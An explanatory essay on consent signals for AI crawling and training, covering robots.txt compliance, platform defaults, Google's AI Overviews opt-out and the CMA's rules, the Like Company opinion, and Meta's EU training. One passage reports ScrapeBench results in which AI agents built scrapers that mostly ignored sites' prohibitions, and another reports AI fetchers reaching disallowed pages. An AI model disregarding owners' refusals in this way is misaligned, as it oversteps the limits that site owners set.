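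Cloudflare has since moved from letting its customers block AI crawlers towards making that choice for them. Since July 2025 it has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper on shopping by AI agents, it now also blocks bots that it classes as agents, by default, on new domains' pages that carry advertisements. Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* dates this change to September 2026.

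A block works only on visitors that the network can recognise, and some AI companies make their crawlers hard to recognise. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked xAI's chatbot about pages on their own servers. The resulting requests were labelled as coming from ordinary Mac browsers, and they came from more than a thousand networks. In a random sample of 100 requests, only 38 came from hosting companies, where crawlers would be expected to run. A site owner who blocked all such requests would also block human readers. It is uncertain how much the law can help. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent, in a dispute over the developer's decision not to disclose that an AI agent was at work.

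A network block cannot refuse one use of a page and allow another when the same crawler collects the page for both. Google lets website owners refuse AI training by naming Google-Extended in robots.txt, but no crawler has that name, so a network block has nothing to act on. Owners who want to refuse only AI training have to rely on Google to obey robots.txt.

A site that blocks unknown programs from everything, including its robots.txt file, can cancel the requests in that file. For its *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), AnswerIndex tried to read the robots.txt files of the 10,000 most popular sites in November 2026, and 715 sites denied access. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler refused in this way may treat the site as having no restrictions, although the block itself may still keep the crawler out.

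### Whether crawlers obey

Liu and colleagues set up their own websites to test which companies' crawlers obey robots.txt. Seven AI crawlers did, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Apple and Meta, and the one run by Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web archive many developers train on. Bytespider, from the Chinese company ByteDance, ignored the file, as did a number of smaller AI-powered apps. A magazine that refused GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, could therefore expect it to stay away.

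Lesser-known crawlers obey robots.txt less fully. *Get In, Decide, Prove* summarises a study of many kinds of crawlers by Taein Kim and colleagues (2025) as showing that crawlers obey stricter instructions less. An opt-out needs the opposite, since the owners who object most write the strictest rules. Some apparent disobedience may come from impostors, because any program can use another company's name.

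AI services now obey robots.txt less often when they retrieve pages to answer questions. In the test by Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT-User obeyed it. Chen and colleagues ran their test between mid-September and mid-November 2026, on two websites they controlled. They put a unique code on each page, asked the AI services questions that could be answered only from that page, and checked their server logs to see which requests arrived.

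| Company | Name its fetcher gives | Reads robots.txt? | How long it may answer from an old copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | No request seen | About 30 minutes |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Yes, within the hour before 99.9% of page requests | A day or more |
| xAI | Ordinary browser | No request traceable to it | A day or more |

Their sites admitted every crawler, so the experiment showed whether a fetcher reads the file but not whether it obeys a refusal. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, August 2026) reports new data in which ChatGPT's fetcher reached sites that had disallowed it. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that the site's file had closed to them. TollBit gains when publishers distrust the file, so its figure deserves some caution,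 but it fits OpenAI's statement in its documentation that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to these fetches because a user starts them.

OpenAI's reasoning has some merit. Browsers aren't expected to consult robots.txt, and when a user gives ChatGPT an address and asks for a summary, the software acts roughly as a browser would. The comparison fails after the page is fetched. Chen and colleagues asked about a page from one account and then, from another account, about a different detail on the same page. The second answer was correct, though their server had received no new request. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all shared pages between customers in this way in every completed trial. A copy used to answer other people's questions resembles a small search index, and robots.txt has long covered search indexes.

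ChatGPT-User may still fetch pages from a site whose owner has disallowed it. OpenAI documents that OAI-SearchBot does obey a refusal, so, as PPC Land observes, a site that refuses both disappears from ChatGPT's search without gaining full control over access to its pages. Refusing AI crawlers may also reduce a site's traffic from other sources. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton, in work also reported by PPC Land, found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. That is far from the extreme harm that would defeat consent on Simmons's account, though a small newsroom would notice it.

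AI companies' own crawlers are no longer the only ones that matter, because an AI agent can now write and run a scraper for anyone who asks. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested six such agents on websites that explicitly prohibit scraping. Under one set of instructions, the agent built on GPT fetched robots.txt every time and the terms of service in 82.8% of cases, yet complied in only 14.2%. Claude complied most often, at 41.5%, and Kimi least often, at 4.7%. With a differently worded prompt, the rate at which Claude checked robots.txt fell from 100% to 1.6%. A website owner can perhaps get OpenAI or Google to respect robots.txt through a contract or a regulator, but it is harder to get everyone who has an agent to do so.

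### How many sites refuse

Many websites began refusing AI crawlers soon after ChatGPT appeared. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) examined the websites behind three large collections of training text. According to *terms.txt* (2026), they found almost no restrictions on AI crawlers in April 2023. A year later, restrictions covered more than 5% of the text in those collections and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

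The newest figures for popular sites are higher than that first 5% but still far from a majority. In November 2026, AnswerIndex could read the files of 6,368 of the 10,000 most popular sites. Of these, 17.8% refused Common Crawl's crawler and 16.8% refused GPTBot, but only 6.7% refused OAI-SearchBot. Many owners evidently distinguish between crawlers for training and crawlers for search. AnswerIndex first published much higher rates, including 25.2% for GPTBot, because it had counted sites that withheld their file as refusals. It corrected the rates four days later.

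News organisations refuse AI crawlers at still higher rates. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) cites a count in which 48% of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. In another count, 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt refused at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of sites that spread misinformation. A developer that honours every refusal would therefore collect a larger share of its news from misinformation sites than one that ignores refusals. People who later ask the model about the news have no say in which sites refuse or whether the developer complies.

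But popular sites and news sites are a small and unusual part of the web. Longpre and colleagues found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, and on 3.4% of a random sample from the same collections. Little was known about what ordinary sites do, or who decides it, until Lawenda's study.

### Who writes the refusal

In October 2026, Marcin Lawenda, at a computing centre in Poznań, visited every domain that Common Crawl had recorded in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and reached 3,445,751 sites. He checked each site's robots.txt and the other places where an owner can object to AI training, such as tags in the home page. Of the sites he reached, 45,837 (1.33%) refused AI training. The share ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In every country, at least 93% of the refusals consisted mainly of lines in robots.txt.

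Lawenda then asked who had written those lines. Many owners never touch the file, because the company that hosts their site or runs their online shop generates it. He compared each file with the templates of known vendors and looked for files that were identical on several sites. He counted a refusal as a vendor default if the vendor's template refuses AI unless the customer changes it, and as a vendor option if the customer has to switch the refusal on. He put identical files without a known template in a third group and treated the rest as individual.

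Vendor defaults accounted for 78% of the refusals on the Czech list, 71% on the Slovak list, and 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Lawenda calls this delegated consent, a consent signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users, although the signals platforms set in his study were mostly refusals.

Most of the Czech and Slovak refusals come from one company, Shoptet, which hosts online shops. Its customers' robots.txt files carry a Content-Signal line that allows search and refuses training. The line appears on 60.3% of its Czech shops, 62.4% of its Slovak shops and 67.0% of its Hungarian ones. Lawenda confirmed that the company, not the shopkeepers, had put it there. He opened a trial shop in November and found those values already selected. He also checked archived copies of 25 shops, and on 23 of them the line had appeared between mid-August and mid-September 2026. Without this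 template, the Czech refusal rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to Germany's.

IdoSell, a Polish shop platform, refuses AI robots in its robots.txt file unless the merchant changes a setting to admit them. In the study, 95.2% of the 2,558 IdoSell shops had the block.

Few customers use a vendor's setting for refusing AI crawlers when they have to turn it on themselves. Squarespace offers a setting that asks AI crawlers to stay away, but it is off by default, and only 0.19% of Squarespace's live sites in the study used it. Cloudflare writes the whole robots.txt file for any customer who turns the feature on. Technology Decisions reported that more than 3.8 million domains used this feature, but in Lawenda's five countries it reached only between 0.32% and 2.09% of the sites that Cloudflare serves. By contrast, settings that were on by default reached 60% to 95% of a vendor's sites.

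Lists made from Common Crawl's records leave out some of the sites that refuse crawlers, because Common Crawl respects robots.txt and a site that refuses its crawler seldom enters its records. Lawenda measured this gap using the Slovak registry, which publishes all 493,505 domains registered under .sk. Lawenda drew 10,000 at random and reached 7,787. The refusal rate among these was 4.30%, against 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so the list had missed about a third of Slovak refusals.

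The random sample also gives a different account of who sets the refusals. In it, vendor defaults made up 30% of refusals instead of 71%, and individual files made up 47%. The headline figure for Slovakia therefore overstates the platforms' power, and the Czech figure probably does too, although there is no public Czech registry list to check it against. But the "individual" label is too broad, since 43% of those files looked machine-generated. When Lawenda ignored trivial differences between files, the individual ones fell to between 0.23% and 0.44% of all reachable sites.

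The study also could not detect blocks in the network, which leave no trace in a file, so it probably understates the role of intermediaries such as Cloudflare. It does not cover whether the refusals are legally valid or whether crawlers obey them. It counted shops that had replaced their platform's file with their own as having no platform, which makes the platforms' effect look somewhat larger than it is. The data do not show what any owner wanted, which only a survey could establish.

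### What silence and refusal are worth as evidence

More than 95% of the sites in all five countries have not refused AI training, but this doesn't show that their owners don't mind. The owner of a shop on IdoSell and the owner of a site on Squarespace may care equally about AI, yet one is about 500 times more likely to have refused, because only the other has to do something to refuse. If not refusing expressed a settled view, a change in a vendor's template would not affect the refusal rate so much.

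The limited evidence on what website owners know points the same way. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, many of these artists wanted to use it to refuse AI crawlers, though most did not trust AI companies to respect it. Simmons's first condition for counting silence as consent is that people know an objection is in order, and artists who have never heard of the file cannot meet that condition. Some silent owners are doubtless content to be crawled. Lawenda suggests that small sites may allow AI crawlers because they want to be visible in AI search.

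Defaults are also a problem for campaigners who cite the number of sites refusing AI training as a count of objectors, because much of that number comes from one decision by Shoptet. A merchant on IdoSell who wants a chatbot to recommend the shop's products may have been invisible to it for months without knowing why. Lawenda adds that the defaults of a few platforms affect how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text remains for training models in those languages, so they also affect people who own no website.

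A developer might be able to ignore a refusal that comes from a platform's default setting, because Lawenda considers it legally unsettled whether such a setting counts as the rightholder's own decision. The argument for ignoring it is that the European legislature chose to permit mining unless the owner objects, and a platform that objects for everybody reverses that choice without the legislature's approval. The argument against is that people who hire a platform leave technical matters to it, much as Kneschke left the wording of his terms to a picture agency. The Hamburg judges accepted the agency's reservation as his.

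The stronger reply is that a developer who discounts refusals because a default produced them must discount silence for the same reason, which leaves no evidence of what most owners think. A mistaken refusal is also easier to correct than a mistaken permission. The merchant who finds the switch can admit the crawlers the next day, but an artist who finds it cannot get the drawings out of a finished model. This is a reason to honor a refusal even when it is unclear whether the owner chose it, at least for training. The reason is weaker for retrieval, since a page that an assistant fetches today does not become part of a model, and refusing the crawler does lose the merchant sales.

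### Three ways to design the setting

Lawenda compares three ways a platform could improve. It can refuse AI crawlers by default and tell customers that it has done so and how to change it. It can ask each new customer at sign-up. Or it can set nothing and leave the choice to the owner. In his view, the first reaches the most sites, the second best ties the signal to an informed choice, and the third gives owners the most autonomy.

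His own figures make the third design's claim to autonomy doubtful. When the matter is left to owners, uptake is about 2% or less, and the law sets a less visible default for everybody else. In the EU, that default allows mining.

Asking at sign-up, as Cloudflare does with new domains, comes closest to Simmons's boardroom. The person concerned is asked at a definite moment, knows that an answer is due, and can give one in a second. But people answer while they are trying to do something else. Research on cookie notices, some of which Lawenda cites, found that preselected options and the position of a notice changed how people responded, and that some notices registered consent before the user had chosen anything. The question also comes too early for a shopkeeper who has not yet written a product description, and too late for existing customers, who are the majority.

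A disclosed default reaches those customers, and it protects people who would never have acted. It also leaves the platform in control of a commercially valuable setting. Liu and colleagues noticed that some popular sites had recently removed their restrictions, probably after signing licensing deals with AI companies. A platform that refuses crawlers on its customers' behalf could later have its own reason to stop, and could do so in a single software release. So the platform has to disclose later changes too, and customers need time to respond before a change takes effect, which is Simmons's second condition.

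### What a refusal does not reach

Even if a site's owner wrote the robots.txt refusal and every crawler obeys it, the refusal doesn't cover copies of its content at other addresses. A developer who wants a magazine's articles may still find them on an aggregator, in an archive or in a dataset that someone else compiled.

Search engines hold copies too, and chatbots draw on them. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave each visiting crawler a different version of the facts. If a chatbot later reported that an invented person came from New York, the researchers could look up which crawler had received "New York". After two months they took ten of the sites offline and added a robots.txt to the other ten that refused all crawlers. They questioned the chatbots again one and two weeks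 later. Both measures largely failed to keep content out of the answers if it was already in a search index. Chatbots often repeated versions that the researchers had served only to search engines' crawlers.

Two weeks is a short time, and indexes do catch up, so the experiment does not show that a refusal never takes effect. It does show that the owner is asking the wrong party, because the magazine can disallow every AI company by name while a search engine, which it needs to reach readers, still passes the articles on. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, even instructions that forbade storing a page seldom changed how long the services reused it, though Anthropic's service began to respect the strictest of these instructions partway through the study.

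People whose work appears on a site someone else runs, such as a poet in the magazine, have no robots.txt file to edit. Liu and colleagues examined more than 1,100 professional artists' websites and found that even artists with their own sites often could not name AI crawlers in robots.txt, because the hosting service controls what they can change.

The magazine's editor decides for the poet whether to block AI crawlers, or the company that hosts the magazine decides for both of them. A poet who objects to training has to persuade the editor to add a line to robots.txt. If the site already blocks the crawlers, a poet who would like future models to know her poems cannot let them in.

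## Google Search: publishers who cannot safely refuse AI answers

An editor who controls a magazine's robots.txt file can refuse OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers by name. Google is harder to refuse because the crawler that indexes the magazine for search also collects text for the AI answers above the results. Until 2026, a publisher that wanted to stay out of those answers had to give up some or all of its place in the search results, which bring many publishers a large share of their readers.

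### One crawler for two products

Googlebot, Google's main crawler, fetches an article, and Google stores a copy in its search index. When someone types a query, ranking software selects pages from the index. For many queries, Google also passes text from such pages to a language model, which writes an answer and links to some of its sources. The answer appears above the ordinary results as an AI Overview, or in AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot. Google and the competition authorities call this use of pages "grounding", another name for retrieval.

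According to Google's guidance for website owners, its AI features can show only pages that are indexed and eligible to appear with a snippet, the few lines of text beneath a headline. An owner could therefore keep a site out of AI answers by blocking Googlebot or removing the site's pages from the index, but either step can also remove the site from Search. Blocking snippets keeps the site listed, but its results show only a headline while competitors' results include a description.

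Google also lets publishers opt out of AI training through the Google-Extended line in robots.txt. But Columbia Journalism Review reports testimony from the American antitrust hearings that Google could still use their content in Search's AI Overviews after they opted out.

Competition lawyers call it tying when a company offers one product only to those who also accept another. Here the publisher is a supplier instead of a customer. To be listed in Search, it also had to supply text for AI answers that might give readers no reason to click. Google told the UK's competition authority that Search is an integrated product and not a collection of separable features. That may be true of how Google builds it, but the two parts affect publishers differently, since a listing sends them readers and an AI answer may keep readers away.

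It is hard to measure how many readers AI answers keep away from publishers' sites. Search Engine Journal cites figures from the analytics firm Chartbeat in which visits from search fell over two years by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium ones and 22% for large ones, though AI answers may not explain all of the decline. The same article describes a randomised field experiment that provides better evidence. When researchers removed AI Overviews from some queries, clicks on ordinary results rose by 38% and users were just as satisfied.

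### An invented publisher

In a hypothetical example, a publisher gets 100,000 visits a month, 60,000 of them from Google. Google then starts answering many of its readers' questions on the results page, and 20,000 of those Google visits disappear. If the publisher refuses by blocking Googlebot and dropping out of Search, it also loses the remaining 40,000, which raises its monthly loss from 20,000 visits to 60,000.

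So the publisher stays, though it still objects. Google could not reasonably take this as agreement, because the publisher would stay even on much worse terms. If AI answers took 50,000 visits instead of 20,000, the publisher would still lose more by blocking the crawler than by staying.

Now suppose Google adds a separate switch that removes a site from AI answers but leaves its ordinary search listing alone. Google can still build the answer from other sites that covered the same story, so most of the readers the publisher lost to AI answers still find what they want without clicking. The publisher also loses any visits that came through links inside the answers. Say these made up 4,000 of its remaining 40,000 Google visits, and 1,000 of the readers it had lost to AI answers return because nobody else had the story.

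| Situation (invented figures) | Visits from Google | All visits |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI answers | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Publisher stays in AI answers | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Publisher blocks Googlebot | 0 | 40,000 |
| Publisher uses the switch, other sites stay | 37,000 | 77,000 |
| Publisher and all comparable sites use the switch | Up to 60,000 | Up to 100,000 |

With the switch, refusing loses the publisher 3,000 visits instead of 40,000, but it is still worse than staying. To break even, the publisher would have to win back 4,000 of its 20,000 lost readers, or one in five. An outlet with exclusive reporting might manage that, but a recipe site probably would not. Most of the lost readers might return if comparable sites refused too, but each of those sites has a reason to stay, because it gains the links that the others give up.

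One could reply that the publisher has no right to those readers. It owns its articles but not the facts in them, and newspapers have always lost readers to rivals with the same story. On Simmons's definition, consent covers only the area where a person is normally free to act. For a publisher, that is its own text, which Google stops using if it respects the switch. The reply is persuasive as long as the other sites freely agreed to let Google use their text, but each of them faces the same choice and may be staying for the same reason.

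### The British requirement

Google now offers such a switch, largely because of a British regulator. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search. The status reflects entrenched market power and does not imply that Google has broken the law, but it lets the CMA impose rules of conduct. On 3 June 2026 the CMA used this power on behalf of publishers, which it defines as anyone who makes content available on the web.

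The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to let publishers withhold their pages from both grounding and training, in Search and in other AI services such as Gemini. Google may not rank or display a site differently in ordinary results because its owner has opted out. It may not retaliate in other countries either, for example by ranking the site lower there. It must also tell publishers how often their pages appear in AI features and how often users click on them, and take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly.

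Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers opt out page by page. That will suit a site where only some of the content is replaceable. The invented publisher, for example, could withhold its exclusives and leave its recipes in.

The requirement protects publishers anywhere in the world, but only for answers shown to users in the UK. The CMA chose this scope partly to reduce the risk that a publisher who opts out would lose traffic to rivals who cannot. The publisher could still lose traffic to rivals who can opt out but choose not to.

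These rules leave two gaps for publishers who opt out. Google doesn't have to remove their pages from models it has already trained, which it told the CMA would not be feasible. And it may not get around an opt-out by, for example, paying another company to crawl the site, but it may still use open-source datasets that contain the site's pages. Many publishers objected to this. The CMA replied that such datasets are available to anyone. That is true, but a publisher who has opted out may not have agreed to be in them either.

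Several respondents wanted an opt-in rule, but the CMA kept the opt-out and treated copyright as a separate matter for the government. Many also wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that publishers could block the AI crawler themselves. The CMA considered this about as effective as better controls but more costly, given the number of sites in Google's index. It also said it would still have to check how Google internally used pages collected for search. A publisher who opts out therefore relies on Google to comply and on the CMA to notice if Google does not.

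Google opposed parts of the plan, arguing that page-level controls would need constant re-crawling. It also argued that letting publishers refuse training separately from grounding outside Search would allow them to keep the traffic while contributing nothing to the models that make it possible, and warned that it would face heavier restrictions than its AI rivals. The CMA saw no evidence that page-level controls would need more crawling, and Google later accepted that they were feasible. The CMA left in place the single setting that governs both training and grounding outside Search.

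Google announced the switch on the day of the decision. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, it covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI Overviews in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Sites that opt out receive no traffic from these features, and Google does not use the choice to rank sites elsewhere in Search. The switch is in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners, and has been available worldwide since 31 August.

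Site owners who use the switch still need Google-Extended to refuse model training and grounding in Gemini, and noindex to leave Search altogether, according to PPC Land. Google's help page says that a section of a site inherits the parent site's setting by default, and that exclusion normally takes effect within a day or two. As with robots.txt, only whoever manages the site can use the switch.

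### Early results

*We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) describes the best-documented trial so far, which involved one website. Shepard switched off AI features for his search-marketing site for 28 days. The site disappeared from AI answers within an hour but kept its ordinary ranking. Before the opt-out, AI features had accounted for about 10% of the site's appearances on Google. Users clicked on those links about 0.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the site overall. By comparing total clicks with and without the opt-out, Shepard estimated that AI features brought in about 21% of the site's clicks from Google.

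Ordinary results also drew slightly more clicks when the site appeared in the AI answer, perhaps because users trusted a name they saw twice. Including this effect, Shepard put the contribution of AI features at 23%. If the same were true of the invented publisher, it would lose 9,200 visits a month by using the switch, instead of 3,000. Shepard warns against applying the figure to other sites. He had worked to make his own site attractive to Google's AI, which probably increased the share of visits he would lose by opting out.

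This is compatible with the field experiment, in which ordinary results gained clicks once AI Overviews were gone. The experiment removed the answers altogether, whereas Shepard removed one site from answers that Google continued to show, which is the only one of the two that a single publisher can do.

Few large publishers seem to have tried Google's AI opt-out. "Everyone is holding off," says Chris Dicker, whose company owns the website Trusted Reviews, in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Google had told publishers how often their pages appeared in AI features but not how many clicks resulted, so they could not work out what they would lose by opting out. Google had until 3 December to give British publishers the click data, and it had not confirmed whether publishers elsewhere would get it. The Professional Publishers Association also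 complains that the opt-out is all or nothing, so a magazine can't leave AI Mode and stay in AI Overviews.

Meanwhile, staying has become more attractive. *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* (Southern, 2026) reported in July that Google was placing its Top Stories carousels of current news articles inside AI Overviews. Google has also made links in AI answers more prominent. David Buttle, founder of the publishers' coalition SPUR, told reporters he believes Google wants to send just enough traffic to keep publishers in without paying them. Better links benefit publishers whatever the motive, and improving an offer because people can leave is the response to exit that economists hope for.

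According to Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, Google has gone further and threatened to exclude publishers who opt out of AI Overviews from its pilot AI deals. The threat may have an innocent explanation, since a company has little reason to pay for content it isn't allowed to use. But if the payments are substantial, publishers who need the money will find it harder to opt out.

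The requirement obliges Google to report how many publishers use each control. A low figure could mean that publishers are content with AI answers, that they are waiting for data, or that they have decided against opting out based on the calculation in the table above. The CMA plans to ask publishers what stops them from using the controls. It has acknowledged their concern that they may be unable to opt out in practice, and says it will consider measures on fair payment if needed.

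### The opinion in Like Company v Google

Part of the dispute has reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, which retrieves press articles and summarises them in reply to users' questions. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice how EU copyright law applies. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. Advocates General advise the Court by proposing a solution, but their opinions do not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

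Szpunar (2026) considers the questions about training in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* inadmissible because they are hypothetical, since nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He discusses them anyway but warns that some of his views are provisional. He concludes that training on press articles involves copying but in principle falls under the EU's exception for text and data mining. He also finds that this exception complies with the rule that copyright exceptions must be confined to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably harm its owner.

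Retrieval is different because EU law gives press publishers their own right over the online use of their publications. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) summarises the two situations in which Szpunar thinks a chatbot falls within that right. Either the chatbot circumvents measures that restrict scraping to get an article, or its answer reproduces the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader can do without the original. A chatbot that restates facts from an openly available page in its own words would seem to fall outside both.

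Google argued that a publisher who leaves its articles open to crawlers has implicitly consented to the use of those articles. Szpunar rejects this at point 227 because the bots that scrape websites for chatbots are not fundamentally different from those that index them for search. Google uses the same bots for both, so blocking them may affect how a website appears in search engines. This reasoning is close to Simmons's test for silence, since a publisher who can object only by risking its place in Search does not show agreement by leaving its site open.

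Szpunar considers at point 235 whether his interpretation strikes a fair balance. Publishers could block scraping and sue over answers that recognisably reproduce their articles, while chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately. He concludes that this leaves publishers in a "strong bargaining position".

### Who can afford to walk away

Thibault Schrepel, who writes on competition law, argues that these two points conflict. A party has the stronger bargaining position if it would lose less than the other side by walking away. Szpunar himself says at point 227 that a publisher that blocks Google's bots risks its place in the search engine that brings it readers. If Google loses one publisher, it can base its answers on another's articles, so Schrepel concludes that only Google can wait in a negotiation.

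Schrepel also objects to how Szpunar arrived at the claim. He counted 34 points in the opinion that make claims about the market. Of these, 18 cite no source and none cites a competition authority, although five authorities have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020. He concedes that lacking a source does not make a claim wrong. But the CMA, which examined the same relationship, describes an imbalance of bargaining power between Google and publishers, which is hard to reconcile with point 235.

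Szpunar's position has some merit. The case concerns Gemini, and a publisher can use Google-Extended to withhold its pages from Gemini without leaving Search. Since August it can also opt out of AI Overviews and stay in Search. Schrepel's point about what publishers lose by blocking therefore applies less strongly to Google's present controls than to the shared crawler alone, although the CMA was concerned that publishers did not understand what Google-Extended covers.

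His point about substitutes still holds after these changes. With the switch, the invented publisher loses 3,000 visits by opting out instead of 40,000, but Google still loses almost nothing. Szpunar is right that chatbots need the press, but a single publisher can withhold only its own articles. If publishers could withdraw or license together, Google would have to weigh the loss of the entire supply. Google may already have to weigh the loss of some individual publishers, such as a financial newspaper whose reporting nobody else can match.

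Earlier experience in the EU supports Schrepel. Two respondents to the CMA's consultation, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, pointed out that EU law already entitled press publishers to refuse use of their content or demand a fee, and argued that Google's greater bargaining power had undermined this right. They recommended compulsory licensing instead of an opt-out.

Szpunar has since accepted a milder remedy. According to the CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), a press release of 19 November on a different case, he considers that a country may require online services to negotiate with publishers under official supervision and to disclose the information needed to set a price. The conditions are that publishers can still refuse permission or give it without charge, and that neither side has to sign. This procedure would help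 publishers who do not know what their articles are worth to Google, but it would not improve their position if the talks fail, because Google could also refuse to sign.

### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission is examining the same relationship under competition law. In 2025 the Independent Publishers Alliance complained that AI Overviews were reducing publishers' traffic and revenue, and that most publishers could not opt out without leaving Search, as Columbia Journalism Review reported. The Commission opened a formal investigation, case AT.40983, on 9 December 2025.

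The European Commission is investigating whether Google used publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without properly compensating them or letting them refuse, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*. The investigation also covers videos uploaded to YouTube. SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025) adds that the Commission will assess whether Google has put developers of rival AI models at a disadvantage by giving itself privileged access to such material.

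The investigation remains open, and the Commission has no legal deadline for finishing it. Google introduced the worldwide switch after the case began. It may address part of the concern about refusal, at least for the period since August 2026, but publishers who stayed in AI answers before then had no such option. The switch also does not address compensation. The case may slow other claims, because national courts must avoid decisions that conflict with the one the Commission is considering.

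## Meta's use of European users' posts to train AI

European users of Facebook and Instagram could keep their accounts while refusing to let Meta, which owns both networks, train AI on their posts. Publishers had no such choice until Google introduced its switch. Under EU data protection law, the choice also helped Meta, because a company can more easily justify using the data of people who have not objected if objecting is easy.

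### What Meta announced

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, that it wanted to train its language models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Users heard about it in June, through an email about a new privacy policy. The campaign group noyb, led by the privacy activist Max Schrems, called on regulators in 11 countries to act. According to The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* (2024), Meta then delayed the training at the DPC's request.

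On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead with the training from 27 May. It would use public posts, comments, photos, captions and videos, and the Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) confirms that this included all such material from past years. Meta would also use people's exchanges with its AI features, which nobody else can see. heise online's *Meta Platforms feeds its AI with data from European customers* adds that Meta promised to leave out public posts from accounts registered to people under 18 and private messages between users.

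Meta notified users in its apps and by email, with a link to an objection form, and said it would "honor all objection forms" (Fortune, 2025). In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch (2025) points out that private messages stay out of training unless someone in the chat shares them with Meta's AI. One member of a family chat can therefore make the others' messages available for training.

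The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published six days before the training began, lists the changes Meta made after the DPC's recommendations: clearer notices, a simpler form that works inside the apps, a longer notice period, and filters meant to remove identifying details. The DPC chose not to prohibit the training, though it did not formally approve it, and told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working.

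### How the right to object makes training lawful

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have one of six legal grounds for using personal data. One is consent, and the regulation's preamble says that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not amount to consent. Meta relied on a different ground, "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f), which requires no agreement from anyone. A company that uses it has to pass three tests:

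1. It pursues a legitimate interest, which may be purely commercial.
2. It needs the data for that purpose, so no equally suitable method would intrude less on people's privacy.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

The third test, the balancing test, depends on how seriously the use affects people and whether they could reasonably have expected it when they handed over the data.

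Article 21 gives people a right to object to any use that rests on this ground. They must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company may continue if it shows compelling grounds. Meta offered more than the law requires by promising to accept every objection.

An objection protects the user who makes it. The chance to object also helps Meta in the balancing test, because a form that people can find and use makes the intrusion less severe. The form is therefore one of the reasons why Meta may use the posts of people who never opened it, even though they have not consented.

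*legal justifications for a default opt-in?*, a blog post about a similar plan by LinkedIn, calls this in effect a pre-ticked box. A reasonable reply is that if refusing is easy, the people with most to lose can protect themselves, and a court then only has to consider what happens to the rest, who may lose little. This argument is about harm, so it doesn't depend on whether silence means consent, but it works only if the people with most to lose have heard of the opt-out form.

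The difficulty of asking permission is a weaker defence for Meta than it was for LAION, which would have had to trace the owners of billions of pictures. Meta knows who its users are and was already sending them a message about the training, so it could have included a yes-or-no question. But it would then have lost the data of everyone who said no or ignored the question.

### The Cologne decision

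A consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an emergency order against the training. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne heard the case on 22 May 2025 and refused the order the next day.

The judges readily accepted that Meta met the first two tests. Meta wanted to offer an assistant adapted to regional habits, which is a specific commercial interest, and they saw no reliable alternative to users' posts. They also refused to make Meta justify each item of data, since nobody could train a large model under that rule.

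In the balancing test, the judges counted in Meta's favour that the posts were already public and search engines could find them. Against this, they weighed the risk that a model may memorise personal details and repeat them, and the fact that Meta can remove data from a finished model only to a limited extent. They also considered whether users could have expected AI training. They found that anyone who posted after 26 June 2024 should have expected it, because Meta had already announced the plan, though it later postponed it. People who posted before that date could not have foreseen it.

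For those older posts, the option to refuse was decisive. Users could make their posts private, although the court accepted that some would find the loss of visibility unreasonable, or keep them public and send the objection form. The judges thought the form was simple enough for an average user and that about six weeks was long enough to decide. They conceded that the choice raises technical questions most users can hardly assess, but said that anyone in doubt was free to object.

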